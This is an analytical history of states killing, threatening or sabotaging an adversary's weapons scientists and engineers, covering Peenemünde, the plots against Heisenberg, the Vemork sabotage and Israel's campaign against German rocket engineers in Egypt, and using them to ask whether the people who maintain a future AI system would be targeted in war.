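# Assassination and sabotage targeting an adversary's scientists and engineers

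## Why states attack scientists and engineers

Since the Second World War, several states have tried to stop an enemy from building a weapon by attacking the people building it. British bombers aimed at the housing of German rocket engineers at Peenemünde in 1943. Israel, by its own count, killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. Between those dates, known or suspected state agents killed, wounded or threatened engineers working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran.

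In a future conflict, one side might take its lead from a particular AI system, or depend on one so heavily that losing it would mean losing the war. Such a side, called an "AI faction" here, might have only a handful of people who can maintain or improve the system. Past attacks on scientists and engineers can help us judge whether those people would be the first humans its enemy attacked. Nobody has fought such a war, so most of the evidence has to come from attacks on rocket, reactor and bomb programs.

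In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark define *scientist targeting* as a state capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The two are writing a book on the practice and have found nearly 100 cases since 1944. Most of the captures date from the end of the Second World War, when Allied and Soviet teams raced each other to German laboratories. Only the threats, injuries and killings matter for the AI question, and the definition should cover engineers as well as scientists. *Sabotage* is covert damage to what these experts need, such as equipment, records and suppliers.

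Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets*, called such plots products of desperation, which a government turns to when it sees a threat to its existence and no military or diplomatic way to deal with it. That explanation fits some older cases better than the latest ones. In June 2025, Israel had a military option, and it killed Iranian scientists in the same days as it bombed Iran's nuclear plants.

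### What the attacker hopes to gain

The most obvious aim is to deprive an adversary of expertise. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that the scientists killed in June 2025 "basically had everything in their mind" (Arab News, *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*, 2025). On this view, killing experts damages a program as destroying its equipment does, but the adversary cannot buy replacements for them.

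An attacker may kill some scientists mainly to scare others away from the work. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear arsenals, suggested in the same report that this was Israel's aim. Zarka more or less agreed, saying that Iranians whom the government asks to join a future weapons programme "will think twice about it". During the war Israel also used social media to threaten a far larger group of scientists with death if they worked on nuclear weapons, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. An attacker can frighten people whose names it does not know, but the approach is weakened by the large number of possible recruits. Podvig asked where the killing would stop, and whether physics students would be next.

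States also attack scientists and engineers to show an enemy government that they know who works for it, can reach those people, and can make continuing more damaging than it expected. Jordan and Whitlark warn that the attacks may instead turn the dead into martyrs, raise public support for the government, and make the state want the weapon more than before.

These aims conflict. A death that passes for an accident removes an expert but frightens hardly anyone. To frighten the victim's colleagues, the attacker has to let them know the killing was deliberate. To send the government a message, the attacker has to let it guess who was responsible, and so risks retaliation.

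### What dies with an expert

When a programme loses a scientist or engineer, the damage depends largely on what that person knew that nobody had written down. Sociologists call this *tacit knowledge*, meaning skill, such as riding a bicycle, that people learn by doing and by working with others and that documents do not fully convey. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons depend heavily on it, even though the physics has been in textbooks for decades.

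Some of their evidence is historical. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which includes the study almost unchanged, gives the example of the Los Alamos laboratory. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. Most of the difficulty had come from engineering that the physicists had taken for granted.

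The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then the designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield came within 25% of it. They made up for this inaccuracy with what they called "judgment", a feel for which parts of the simulation to trust and which small changes in a weapon would matter. One designer had tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but could not. A newcomer who already knew the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate from the interviews, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976.

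Fifty is a small number for a superpower, and an attacker might conclude that killing a few people could do serious damage. But the designers had a stake in the answer. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and it helped their case to argue that only people who have run tests can be trusted with these weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this problem, and reply that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment either. They also concede that their interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons, and that cruder designs leave more room for error.

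Attempts to copy a bomb are a better test because they show how useful documents are without their authors. In 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain, which had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, took five years. Both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, so nobody can say how much of that time was due to a lack of skill.

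MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented" if every country stopped designing them for long enough, say two generations, that the people with judgment died without successors. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would have the diagrams but would still have to reinvent much of the rest. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that later builders would at least know a bomb was possible, that civilian reactors and conventional munitions would keep some of the related skills alive, and that a crude bomb might need less skill than the big national programmes had used. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a body without necessarily stopping it.

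A campaign of killings does much less damage than two generations of idleness, which would leave no practitioners. Colleagues, deputies and students who worked beside the dead can continue the programme. The Soviet Union went from a spy's documents to a bomb in four years without access to the original designers, so killing some of the designers in a programme with similar resources should usually delay it by less than four years. Poorer or less skilled programmes could be delayed longer.

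There is also evidence that novices can get quite far in designing a bomb. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the "Nth Country Experiment", which the Livermore laboratory in California ran in the 1960s. The laboratory asked three young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of nuclear weapons, to produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they did not have to build the bomb, which is the stage where the Soviet and British teams had struggled.

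### "Knowledge cannot be bombed"

Governments and analysts who doubt that attacks work tend to argue that bombing cannot destroy knowledge. David Lammy, then British foreign secretary, told Parliament in June 2025 that strikes could not destroy what Iran had learned over several decades. Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, made the same point in December 2026. He added that the students of the murdered professors were now working as engineers (Кондратьева, 2026, *Атомную промышленность Ирана не уничтожить военными ударами, заявили в ОАЭИ*).

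Agahi (2026) argues in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* that a state can dismantle a warhead or a centrifuge, but the tacit knowledge stays with the scientists. This is also the best argument for killing the scientists. If the crucial skill is in people's heads, an assassination can remove skill that a raid on an empty laboratory would leave intact. The argument counts against assassination only if enough other people have the same skill.

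Analysts disagree about whether killing scientists does lasting damage to Iran's nuclear programme. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, told the Associated Press that Iran had substitutes "in maybe the next league down" who would get the job done eventually. The Institute for Science and International Security rejects the claim that killing scientists can't destroy knowledge, because people can forget knowledge, lose it or suppress it. It thinks that in a programme so afraid of leaks, only a few people are likely to have known how the most recent work fitted together. That is plausible, but the Institute infers it from the programme's secrecy, and outsiders have no staff list to check it against.

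In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an essay in the CIA's journal, Dennis takes a middle position. A programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, but the lack is unlikely to stop it. Dennis also points out that equipment can replace human skill. Copying DNA in a laboratory once took a technician with "golden hands", but now a machine that anyone can buy does it. Once equipment can replace an expert's skill, the expert is no longer worth much as a target.

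### A simple model of delay

Two extreme cases make the disagreement easier to pin down. The numbers in them are invented.

Suppose a programme has 200 people who can all do each other's jobs, and an attacker kills 10 of them. The programme slows by about 5%. If hiring replacements takes a year, it loses roughly two and a half weeks of work.

Now suppose that one person is the only one who can do a certain step, and that the step lies on the *critical path*, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date. What counts is the *replacement time*, meaning how long the programme needs to find or train someone who can do the work, and the slack, meaning how long it can wait before it needs that step:

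$$\text{delay} = \max(0,\ \text{replacement time} - \text{slack})$$

If replacing the victim takes 18 months and the programme will need their work in 12 months, the killing delays the programme by 6 months. It causes no delay if the programme will not need the work for two years, or if a deputy can take over in a few weeks, however famous the victim was.

Real programmes lie somewhere between these cases, and the attacker usually does not know where. The model explains why killing an expert and his deputies together can do far more damage than killing the same number of people in unrelated jobs, since the deputies could have replaced him quickly. Jordan and Whitlark describe the scientists killed in June 2025 as potential successors to Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's weapons work, who died in an attack in 2020.

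How much a killing delays a programme also depends on what else is holding the programme up. If bombs have closed a plant for three years, killing a specialist who is needed only after it reopens, and who can be replaced in 18 months, causes no further delay. If the specialist was needed to rebuild the plant, the killing prolongs the closure. Fitzpatrick said that destroying facilities and killing people together sets a programme back further than either alone, which is true in the second case but not the first.

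In the model, if fear makes 10 of the 200 resign, the programme loses as much as if they had died. It loses the same amount if nobody leaves but all 200 spend 5% of their time on bodyguards, secrecy and looking for informers. The model leaves out the government's reaction. A state that responds to an attack by doubling the budget may finish sooner than it would have without the attack.

### Who did it, and what it achieved

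Most of these attacks were covert, so *attribution*, the judgement of who carried them out, varies in certainty and can change as officials talk and archives open. Attribution is most certain when a state admits an attack, as Israel did in June 2025. Other attacks are widely reported as a state's work without an admission. Many people blame Israel for killing Fakhrizadeh, for example, though it had not admitted to it. Weaker evidence supports only an allegation. Jordan and Whitlark write that Israel's intelligence service "allegedly" bombed the home of an Italian engineer in 1980, as a warning to Europeans who worked on Iraq's nuclear project. In other cases the attacker is unknown, and sometimes it is unclear whether there was an attack. Writing about five Iranian scientists and engineers killed or injured by early 2012, Tobey described "confirmed or possible" attempts and said it was unclear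 who was responsible.

Estimates of what an attack achieved are even less reliable, partly because attackers want to show that the killing was worth it and their victims want to show that they are unhurt. Zarka said that Israel had thrown the Iranian programme back by "quite a number of years", and JNS's *Israel Believes Iranian Nuclear Program Was Set Back By Years* reports that Israeli military intelligence also spoke of years. One Iranian official said that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, but the president of the Tehran university that had lost five of them admitted that their loss had left a gap that would take time to fill. His admission deserves more weight than either side's boasts because it went against his own side's interest.

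Outside analysts have less reason to exaggerate, but they also have less information. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, reported that early intelligence assessments and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested the strikes of June 2025 had set Iran's programme back by perhaps only months, although Donald Trump had said they obliterated it. Those estimates covered the whole programme, including the bombed plants, so nobody can use them to work out the effect of the killings alone.

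Estimates of how far the killings set Iran back also differ because they often measure different things. "Set back" can mean the time until a country enriches uranium again, or the time until it has a warhead that fits on a missile, and killing weapons designers delays the warhead much more. The delay also depends on what the country would otherwise have done. American intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was not actively building a bomb in 2025. If they were right, the killings lengthened the time Iran would need if it ever decided to build one. That may matter a lot to Israel, even though the killings delayed no bomb already in progress.

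People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether an attack worked, because some judge it by whether it ended the programme and others by how long it delayed it. Lova Rinel, an analyst in Paris, said that Fakhrizadeh's killing had delayed Iran's programme but not ended it, and that killing therefore does not work. Zarka, without admitting that Israel had killed Fakhrizadeh, argued that each such setback had gained a little time and that Iran still had no bomb.

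## German rocket engineers and physicists in the Second World War

On the night of 17–18 August 1943, nearly 600 British bombers attacked the German army's rocket centre at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. They aimed first at the housing estate where the engineers and their families slept. Published estimates of how long the raid delayed the German rocket vary from roughly nothing to six months. This is a wide range for an attack that should be easier to judge than a covert killing, since Britain openly acknowledged it, survivors on both sides described it, and historians have had eighty years to study the records.

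American officials considered kidnapping or killing Werner Heisenberg, the physicist they feared was building an atomic bomb for Hitler. They never carried out these plans, and Germany had given up on the bomb before anyone proposed the first one.

### Why Britain bombed the engineers' homes

Britain was worried about the V-2, a ballistic missile with a warhead of just under a ton and a range of about 200 miles. The first hint of it came in November 1939, when an anonymous informant sent British diplomats in Oslo a report that mentioned rockets and a research station at Peenemünde. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, the report covered so many subjects that officials suspected a hoax. For the next three years they heard almost nothing more about the rockets.

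The Military Intelligence Museum's *1943 Operation Hydra* traces the later intelligence, which arrived piecemeal. A reconnaissance pilot photographed the site in May 1942, but the interpreters could not explain three large circular embankments and turned to more urgent work. More reports of rockets arrived over the winter. In April 1943 the Chiefs of Staff told Churchill about them, and his son-in-law Duncan Sandys took charge of an inquiry. In June, construction workers from Luxembourg smuggled out a sketch map, and R. V. Jones, an Air Ministry scientist who advised the intelligence services, identified objects on new photographs as large rockets.

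Nobody in London knew how dangerous the rockets were. One British estimate, in *Flying Bombs and Rockets*, a chapter of an RAF history, assumed ten tons of explosive in each rocket and one rocket an hour on London for a month, and predicted 108,000 deaths. The real warhead was about a tenth of that size. Air Scientific Intelligence (1943) was more accurate in an interim report of 26 June. It thought that production was small and that the Germans probably still had trouble controlling the rocket in flight, but the only immediate countermeasure it could see was to bomb Peenemünde.

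Ministers and service chiefs met three days later. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, still suspected a hoax meant to draw bombers away from German cities. Jones answered that Peenemünde was an important research station in any case, and the group ordered the heaviest possible night attack. The bombers had to wait until mid-August for a night long enough to hide them on the way.

The plan's three aiming points were the estate, the factory where rockets were to be built, and the experimental works. According to the Memorial Flight Club's *The Peenemunde Raid* (2023), the primary objective was to kill as many of the research and development staff as possible, and damage to the buildings and documents came second. *The Peenemünde Raid 17-18 August 1943*, a post on an aviation forum, ranks the experimental works first, the factory second and the killing of staff third. A forum post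 is weak evidence, and the estate was the first target of the night, which supports the Memorial Flight Club's ranking. On either ranking, Britain meant to kill the engineers. The American military lawyer Hays Parks later held that wartime weapons scientists were lawful targets, but the estate also housed people who had nothing to do with rockets. Between three and four thousand people lived there, and it had its own school.

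Under the same order, Bomber Command would repeat the attack on the following nights if it failed, within practical limits and regardless of its own losses. Officers falsely told the crews that the Germans were developing a radar at Peenemünde that would help fighters find them. This gave the crews a reason to bomb accurately and meant they could reveal nothing about rockets if captured.

### The night of the raid

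The force consisted of 324 Lancasters, 218 Halifaxes and 54 Stirlings. They bombed from about 8,000 feet instead of the usual 19,000, by moonlight, while Group Captain John Searby stayed over the target and corrected the aim by radio. Eight fast Mosquitoes flew to Berlin as a decoy, and the German night fighters followed them.

The first markers landed in the wrong place, so many bombers in the opening wave dropped their bombs about three kilometres beyond the estate, on the Trassenheide labour camp. An unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare describes more than three thousand foreign labourers there, mostly from eastern Europe, trapped in barracks or behind barbed wire. Hundreds of them died. Later aircraft found the estate and destroyed at least three-quarters of its houses.

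The second and third waves targeted the factory and the experimental works, but many of their bombs also overshot and hit the estate and the camp again. At least 25 buildings in the experimental works burned or were damaged, including the headquarters, which Wernher von Braun, the centre's technical director, entered with a secretary during the fire to rescue secret documents. The wind tunnels and the guidance laboratories were almost undamaged. Defense Media Network's *Operations Crossbow and Hydra* describes the wave against the factory as the only one that put most of its bombs on target, but according to the Military Intelligence Museum, the factory suffered fairly light damage.

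By the third wave, the German fighters had realised that Berlin was a decoy, and they arrived in force. Britain lost 40 bombers, 29 of them from that wave.

Most of the senior engineers reached shelters or trenches in time. In *Operation Hydra*, Kurzweg (2018) recalls sitting, aged six, in the basement of a row house with his mother, brother, sister and the family's maid. Thin partition walls had been put in between the basements a few months earlier so that families could break through to the neighbours if their own house collapsed. Kurzweg's father, who headed research in the supersonic wind tunnel, was the kind of man the raid was meant to kill. He was working that night in one of the buildings the bombers hardly damaged, and cycled home in the morning.

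### Who died

The rocket programme lost two senior men: Walter Thiel, who led engine development, and Erich Walther, whom Kurzweg calls a chief engineer. Thiel died with his wife and two children when a bomb hit their shelter directly. Their house was relatively undamaged.

| Group | Deaths | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Senior rocket engineers | 2 | Thiel and Walther |
| Germans on the ground, all told | about 180 | Kurzweg, from plaques in the cemetery |
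| Foreign labourers | about 500 to 600 | Weapons and Warfare |
| Concentration camp prisoners | 18 | A fellow prisoner's later report |
| British aircrew | 243 | Memorial Flight Club |

Some of these numbers are rough. Kurzweg counted the plaques more than fifty years after the raid, and he puts the dead at the labour camp at "well over 300", lower than most accounts. The labourers' deaths are the least certain because the early counts were poor. An official at Peenemünde first guessed that more than a thousand people had died in all, and General Walter Dornberger, who ran the army's rocket programme, later put the total at 732 or 735. The Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *The Bombing of Peenemünde* also puts the deaths at 18 for the prisoners, who worked as forced labour in rocket production.

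Searby gave a very different figure in The National Archives' *Extracts from the account of the raid on Peenemunde*, where he described as "a kind of bonus" the later discovery that the attack had killed 250 scientific workers of varying importance. That cannot be right if Dornberger's total of 735 deaths is even close. Subtracting the 500 to 600 foreign labourers leaves at most about 235 people, including wives, children and the young women of the Labour Service, whose quarters near the beach were hit especially hard. Someone may have counted every German who died on the estate as scientific staff. Searby's account is also wrong about British losses. It lists 41 Lancasters lost, but the 40 aircraft that failed to return were of three types, and only 23 were Lancasters.

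Britain therefore lost more than a hundred airmen for each of the two senior engineers the raid killed. The raid also killed some 500 to 600 foreign labourers, many of whom Germany had brought there by force. Labourers from the same camps had given Britain some of its information about the rockets.

### How long the raid delayed the rocket

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) judged the attacks on Peenemünde "not effective", a judgment that covered both the August raid and later American daylight raids. The German propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, guessed in his diary that the August raid had set preparations back "four or even eight weeks". Defense Media Network puts the delay to full production at about six weeks. The Military Intelligence Museum, the Memorial Flight Club and Kurzweg give a delay of about two months, and Searby's account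 gives six months.

Goebbels is the best of these witnesses because he had no reason to flatter the RAF and wrote before anyone had a reputation to defend over the question, though he also wrote when the damage looked worse than it was. The later estimates agree on about two months, but they may not be independent, because popular histories of the raid copy figures from one another. Searby had led the attack, and the account that gives six months also gives the impossible figure of 250 scientists. One to two months seems a fair estimate of the disruption.

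The disruption at Peenemünde may not have delayed the weapon, however. The first V-2s hit their targets in September 1944, more than a year after the raid. The official history attributes the slow progress after the first fully successful flight in October 1942 partly to serious technical faults, including warheads that exploded too early, and partly to fights between German agencies over how to make and use the rocket. The Military Intelligence Museum also cites successful raids on the firms that made components. In terms of the previous section's model, the schedule may have had slack. If the warheads would have held up the rocket until the late summer of 1944 anyway, a factory that lost two months in 1943 could have caught up without delaying any launch.

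The Memorial Flight Club argues that the delay saved many lives, because V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets together killed about 1,400 people a month in England. The argument holds for the V-2s if the delay lasted until they came into use, but not for the V-1s, which the Luftwaffe tested at the western end of the site. British intelligence did not yet know what went on there, and the bombers did not attack it.

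### How much of the delay came from killing people

The engineers' deaths probably caused very little of the delay. Weapons and Warfare calls Thiel the only really irreplaceable loss and says rocket engine development at Peenemünde suffered without him. *Walter Thiel*, a paper for an astronautics congress, reports that Thiel's team had chosen the rocket's fuel and worked out the best mixture of ethanol and oxygen, and that he was von Braun's deputy for research and development.

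The V-2's engine already worked when Thiel died in August 1943. Ten months earlier, in October 1942, a test flight had reached a height of more than fifty miles. Whoever took over from Thiel had a tested design and the team that had built it with him, including Konrad Dannenberg, who later became well known for his part in the American Saturn programme. Thiel's death must have set back improvements to the engine and the rockets planned to follow the V-2 more than the V-2 itself. An attack that killed him in 1940, when his group moved to Peenemünde, could have done far more harm, but Britain was then in no position to make one and did not yet understand what was going on there.

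The loss of housing probably mattered more than the deaths. Thousands of employees and relatives needed somewhere to live, and Kurzweg's family left for Bavaria within days. According to the RAF history, the bombs completely destroyed the drawing office of the main workshops. Losing drawings slows a programme even if the people who made them survive. But survivors can redraw what they remember, and von Braun had saved some of the papers. Kurzweg, whose father was back at the wind tunnel almost at once, thought the research buildings could resume work nearly immediately.

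The raid probably did the most damage by forcing the Germans to move rocket development and production to other sites. The Military Intelligence Museum attributes the two-month delay to this move. A few days after the attack, the German leadership decided to put rocket production underground, out of bombers' reach. Allied bombs had already damaged two other rocket assembly sites by accident that summer, which gave it further reason to do so. The new factory, in tunnels in central Germany, used prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp as labour. About 20,000 of the camp's 60,000 prisoners died. The decision also gave the SS a much larger role in the rocket programme. The raid was not responsible for all of this, but it set off the move, and British planners had not foreseen the consequences.

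The historians Frederick Ordway and Mitchell Sharpe, quoted by Defense Media Network, thought that failing to kill the technical staff was perhaps the raid's greatest failure. Bomber Command did not know that it had failed. Its order had called for another attack if the first one went wrong, but the photographs showed such destruction that both the RAF and the Americans cancelled their follow-up attacks. The planners had in effect used damage to the housing estate to measure harm to the staff. This was a poor measure because the photographs showed roofless houses but could not show that the engineers had been in the trenches outside.

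The surviving engineers later became valuable to Germany's former enemies. The wind tunnel and its staff moved to Bavaria, and Kurzweg's father went from there to the United States, where he became chief scientist at NASA. Other German rocket engineers later worked for Egypt.

### The plans to kidnap or kill Heisenberg

Heisenberg had won a Nobel Prize for helping to create quantum mechanics, and many of the physicists who worked on the American bomb had known him before the war. Several were refugees from Germany and Austria who assumed that he could build a bomb if anyone in Germany could. In a 1991 letter to the *New York Review of Books* about Heisenberg's war record, the writer Thomas Powers described how intelligence reaching Britain and America seemed to confirm their fear of a German bomb.

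In October 1942 two of the refugees, Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, heard that Heisenberg was due to lecture in Zurich. Weisskopf wrote to Robert Oppenheimer to propose that agents kidnap Heisenberg there, and offered to help in person. Oppenheimer passed the idea to his superiors, but nothing came of it. The American Institute of Physics lists trips by Heisenberg to Switzerland in 1942 and 1944, and he returned safely from each.

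Kidnapping Heisenberg would have been much harder than killing him, but he could have told his captors how far Germany had got, which the Allies badly wanted to know. By 1944 the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, had considered several schemes to "deny Germany his brain", in War History Online's words. In one, a former Los Angeles policeman was to bring him out through Switzerland, then parachute with him into the Mediterranean, where a submarine would be waiting. The OSS abandoned all of these schemes.

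It sent Moe Berg instead, a former Boston Red Sox catcher with a law degree, a gift for languages and no formal training in physics. Berg was to attend a lecture that Heisenberg gave in Zurich on 18 December 1944. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Baseball Player-Turned-Spy*, he was to kill Heisenberg if the physicist gave any sign that Germany was close to a bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History gives a lower threshold, under which Berg was to kill him at any indication that the Germans were working on one.

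Heisenberg lectured on a different part of physics. Berg attended the lecture with a pistol in his pocket, then arranged through Paul Scherrer, the Swiss host and an OSS source, to join Heisenberg at dinner. Berg heard nothing alarming there either and let Heisenberg go home.

The popular story, in which Berg saw through Heisenberg and realized that Germany had no bomb, may give Berg too much credit. His biographer Nicholas Dawidoff, cited by Smithsonian magazine, thinks that Berg's German was rusty, though the museum calls it fluent, and that he probably judged the lecture largely by the faces of the physicists around him. If Dawidoff is right, Heisenberg's life depended on how an amateur interpreted those faces. Berg could easily have reached the opposite conclusion about the bomb, because Heisenberg knew a lot about uranium and might have said so to a colleague over dinner.

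Tobey cites the American plan against Heisenberg as an example of his view that such plots are products of desperation. That description fits 1942, when Germany held most of Europe and nobody in Washington knew what its physicists were doing, better than it fits December 1944. Italian physicists whom Berg had interviewed that summer thought a German bomb would have taken at least a decade, and American investigators had since found papers in Strasbourg which suggested that Germany neither had a bomb nor could build one soon. The OSS went ahead because this evidence left some doubt about a weapon that could destroy a city, and because the mission risked only one agent.

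### How far the Germans had got

The German army took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin at the start of the war and made it the centre of research into uses of nuclear fission. Walker (2014) notes in *Eine Waffenschmiede* ("A Weapons Forge") that the army put one of its own physicists, Kurt Diebner, in charge. Heisenberg began as an adviser. The army later concluded, as Gottstein explains, that a bomb would be extremely expensive, take too long and do nothing to win the war, and it returned the institute to civilian control. Heisenberg became director in the summer of 1942, but there was no bomb project for him to take over. Diebner went back to the army's own facilities and ran a separate group.

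All this happened before Weisskopf wrote to Oppenheimer in October. For the rest of the war, German physicists worked on an experimental reactor, which they never got to run. Heisenberg's visit to Niels Bohr in Copenhagen in 1941 had helped sustain Allied fear of a German bomb. Bohr, who escaped from Denmark two years later, brought a sketch to Los Alamos that he believed showed Heisenberg's design for a bomb. Powers relates that Bethe and his colleagues immediately recognized it as a reactor and wondered whether the Germans planned to drop one on London.

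Historians and physicists still disagree about why Germany got no further towards an atomic bomb, and the disagreement affects what killing Heisenberg would have achieved. Powers believes that Heisenberg deliberately steered officials away from the bomb. He notes that Heisenberg told some of them it would need about two tons of uranium-235, a rare kind of uranium, after telling a colleague that a few kilograms would do. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein replied that Heisenberg never seriously worked out the amount until after Hiroshima and was not very good at this kind of engineering. March also blamed technical misjudgement, along with research scattered across many laboratories and leaders who in 1940 expected to win the war by 1943. Gottstein thinks the reasons were cost and time, rather than moral scruples or incompetence.

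*A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995) reproduces a talk that Heisenberg gave to senior research officials in February 1942. The talk shows that he understood the basic ways of obtaining material for a bomb, which counts against the idea that he simply did not understand the problem. It does not show whether he wanted to build a bomb or could have built one.

Killing Heisenberg in 1944 would not have delayed a German bomb on any of these accounts. If Germany stopped because of cost, his death would have changed nothing. If Powers is right that he was holding the others back, or Bernstein is right that he was leading them badly, a replacement might have done better. Diebner's group would have carried on either way. The Americans had picked the most famous physicist in Germany and assumed that the German project depended on him because they would have wanted him on their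 own.

### Attacking a material instead of a person

The Allies also used sabotage to delay German nuclear research. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs something to slow its neutrons, and the Germans had chosen heavy water, a rare form of water that contains a heavier kind of hydrogen. Nearly all of their supply came from one plant, at Vemork in occupied Norway. In February 1943 a small team of Norwegian saboteurs, trained in Britain, destroyed the plant's heavy-water equipment and stock, with no deaths on either side.

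The sabotage had a clearer target than the raid on Peenemünde. The Germans could not shelter heavy water in trenches during an attack, as they could people, and another plant could not easily take over production. The saboteurs also saw the heavy water run down the drain, so they knew what they had destroyed. According to Bernstein, Bethe thought Heisenberg had badly underestimated how much heavy water his reactor needed, so losses of it hurt the German project at a weak point.

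The Germans repaired the plant within months. American bombers attacked it in November 1943, killing about twenty Norwegian civilians, and the Germans then decided to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across Lake Tinn, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegians. These later attacks killed bystanders even though the target was a material rather than people. The sabotage and bombing set back the German reactor, but Germany was not on course to build a bomb, so the Allies gained much less than they believed at the time.

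## German rocket engineers in Egypt, 1962–1965

In the early 1960s a small team of West German engineers, some of them veterans of Peenemünde, built rockets for Egypt. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, tried to stop them. It abducted their main supplier, sent them bombs by post and threatened one engineer through his daughter. Its agents probably also fired the shot that nearly killed an electronics specialist. Most writers call the campaign Operation Damocles, but the Mossad called it Operation Vitamin, according to *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oren, 2022), which describes an internal Mossad study from 1982 that the agency has since released. The Mossad's historians were not sure that the campaign had been worthwhile.

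### A team of about twenty

Egypt lost its air force in the Suez war of 1956, when Israel, Britain and France attacked it. The historian Khaled Fahmy argues that President Gamal Abdel Nasser then wanted missiles to deter another attack, in a talk summarised in EUME's *The History of the Egyptian Missile Project in the 1950s and 1960s* (2024). Egypt had very few people who could design missiles, and *Nasser and the Missile Age in the Middle East* (Sirrs, 2007) gives this shortage as the reason Cairo turned to Germans.

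The fullest archival account, Riegler's German-language *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“* ("Agents, Scientists and 'Death Rays'", 2014), shows that most of the hundreds of foreign specialists in Egypt worked on jet aircraft. The rockets came from a separate plant near Cairo, Factory 333, which had at most twenty Germans, more than half of them young engineers and technicians. That number comes from the team's leader, Wolfgang Pilz, who liked to play the project down. An extract from Ronen Bergman's history of Israeli assassinations, *Rise and Kill First*, published in The Jerusalem Post as *An atmosphere of near panic*, gives a figure of about 35, still few enough that an attacker could have learned every name.

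Most of the team came from a jet propulsion institute in Stuttgart that had too many funders and too little work. West Germany had agreed not to build rockets with a range of more than 32 kilometres, so ambitious rocket engineers had to look abroad. The institute's founder, Eugen Sänger, also went to Cairo, but gave up the work in 1961 after the West German transport minister, whose ministry subsidised the institute, demanded the dismissal of everyone involved. Sänger's colleagues responded to the same demand by moving to Egypt permanently. Pressure from Bonn had therefore removed the team's most eminent member before the first bomb, but it had also tied the others more closely to Nasser because it offered them no alternative.

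In the summer of 1962 Nasser paraded his rockets through Cairo and boasted that they could reach any point south of Beirut. Israel soon learned that they lacked a working guidance system, the instruments and controls that keep a rocket on course. It also obtained a letter from Pilz ordering parts for 900 rockets, including 2,700 gyroscopes. Bergman quotes a Mossad report on the "near panic" that followed, and says the letter made Israeli experts fear radioactive or chemical warheads.

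Isser Harel, the head of the Mossad, concluded that Egypt could not mass-produce the rockets until it solved the guidance problem, that it needed the Germans to solve it, and that the project would collapse without them. He proposed kidnapping or killing them. In terms of the earlier model, he thought he had found the critical path. But the Germans had not solved the guidance problem, so it was unclear whether killing them would deprive Egypt of a skill or just of a team that was stuck.

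### Who the attacks hurt

According to Riegler, the Mossad began with threatening letters. He next lists an aircraft crash in West Germany in July 1962, which may not have been an attack. It killed the wife of Hassan Kamil, an arms dealer who recruited and supplied specialists for Egypt. Kamil had changed his plans at the last moment. Nobody established the cause of the crash. It came more than a month before Harel, by Bergman's account, went to Europe to put his plan into action, which is one reason to be careful about blaming Israel.

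On 11 September 1962 Heinz Krug disappeared in Munich. Krug had managed the Stuttgart institute and now ran a company that bought sheet metal, valves and measuring equipment for the rocket builders. Police found his car two days later but never found him. Everything else reported about his fate comes from Israeli testimony. In Bergman's account, Harel targeted Krug after failing to find Pilz. Mossad agents took Krug to Israel, where he talked for months about how the project was organised and offered to go home and spy for them. Harel thought that too risky and had him shot.

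Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* and International Business Times' *Otto Skorzeny* give a rival account, in which Skorzeny, a former SS commando working for Israel, killed Krug in Germany. This account also comes from Mossad sources. It is hard to reconcile with another Israeli account, cited by Riegler, that the Mossad first approached Skorzeny in August 1963, eleven months after Krug vanished. Riegler warns that much of the literature on the campaign gives no references and that some of its writers were close to Israel's security services. Bergman's version is probably the better of the two because it is more detailed and quotes an internal report, but no German or Egyptian record confirms it.

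On 27 November, a letter bomb addressed to Pilz badly injured his secretary, Hannelore Wende, when she opened it. The next day a parcel bomb exploded in the mail room of Factory 333, killing five Egyptian workers and injuring ten. Neither bomb killed a German engineer. Oren confirms from the Mossad study that the agency arranged for such bombs, and mentions wounded secretaries and laboratory assistants but not the five deaths.

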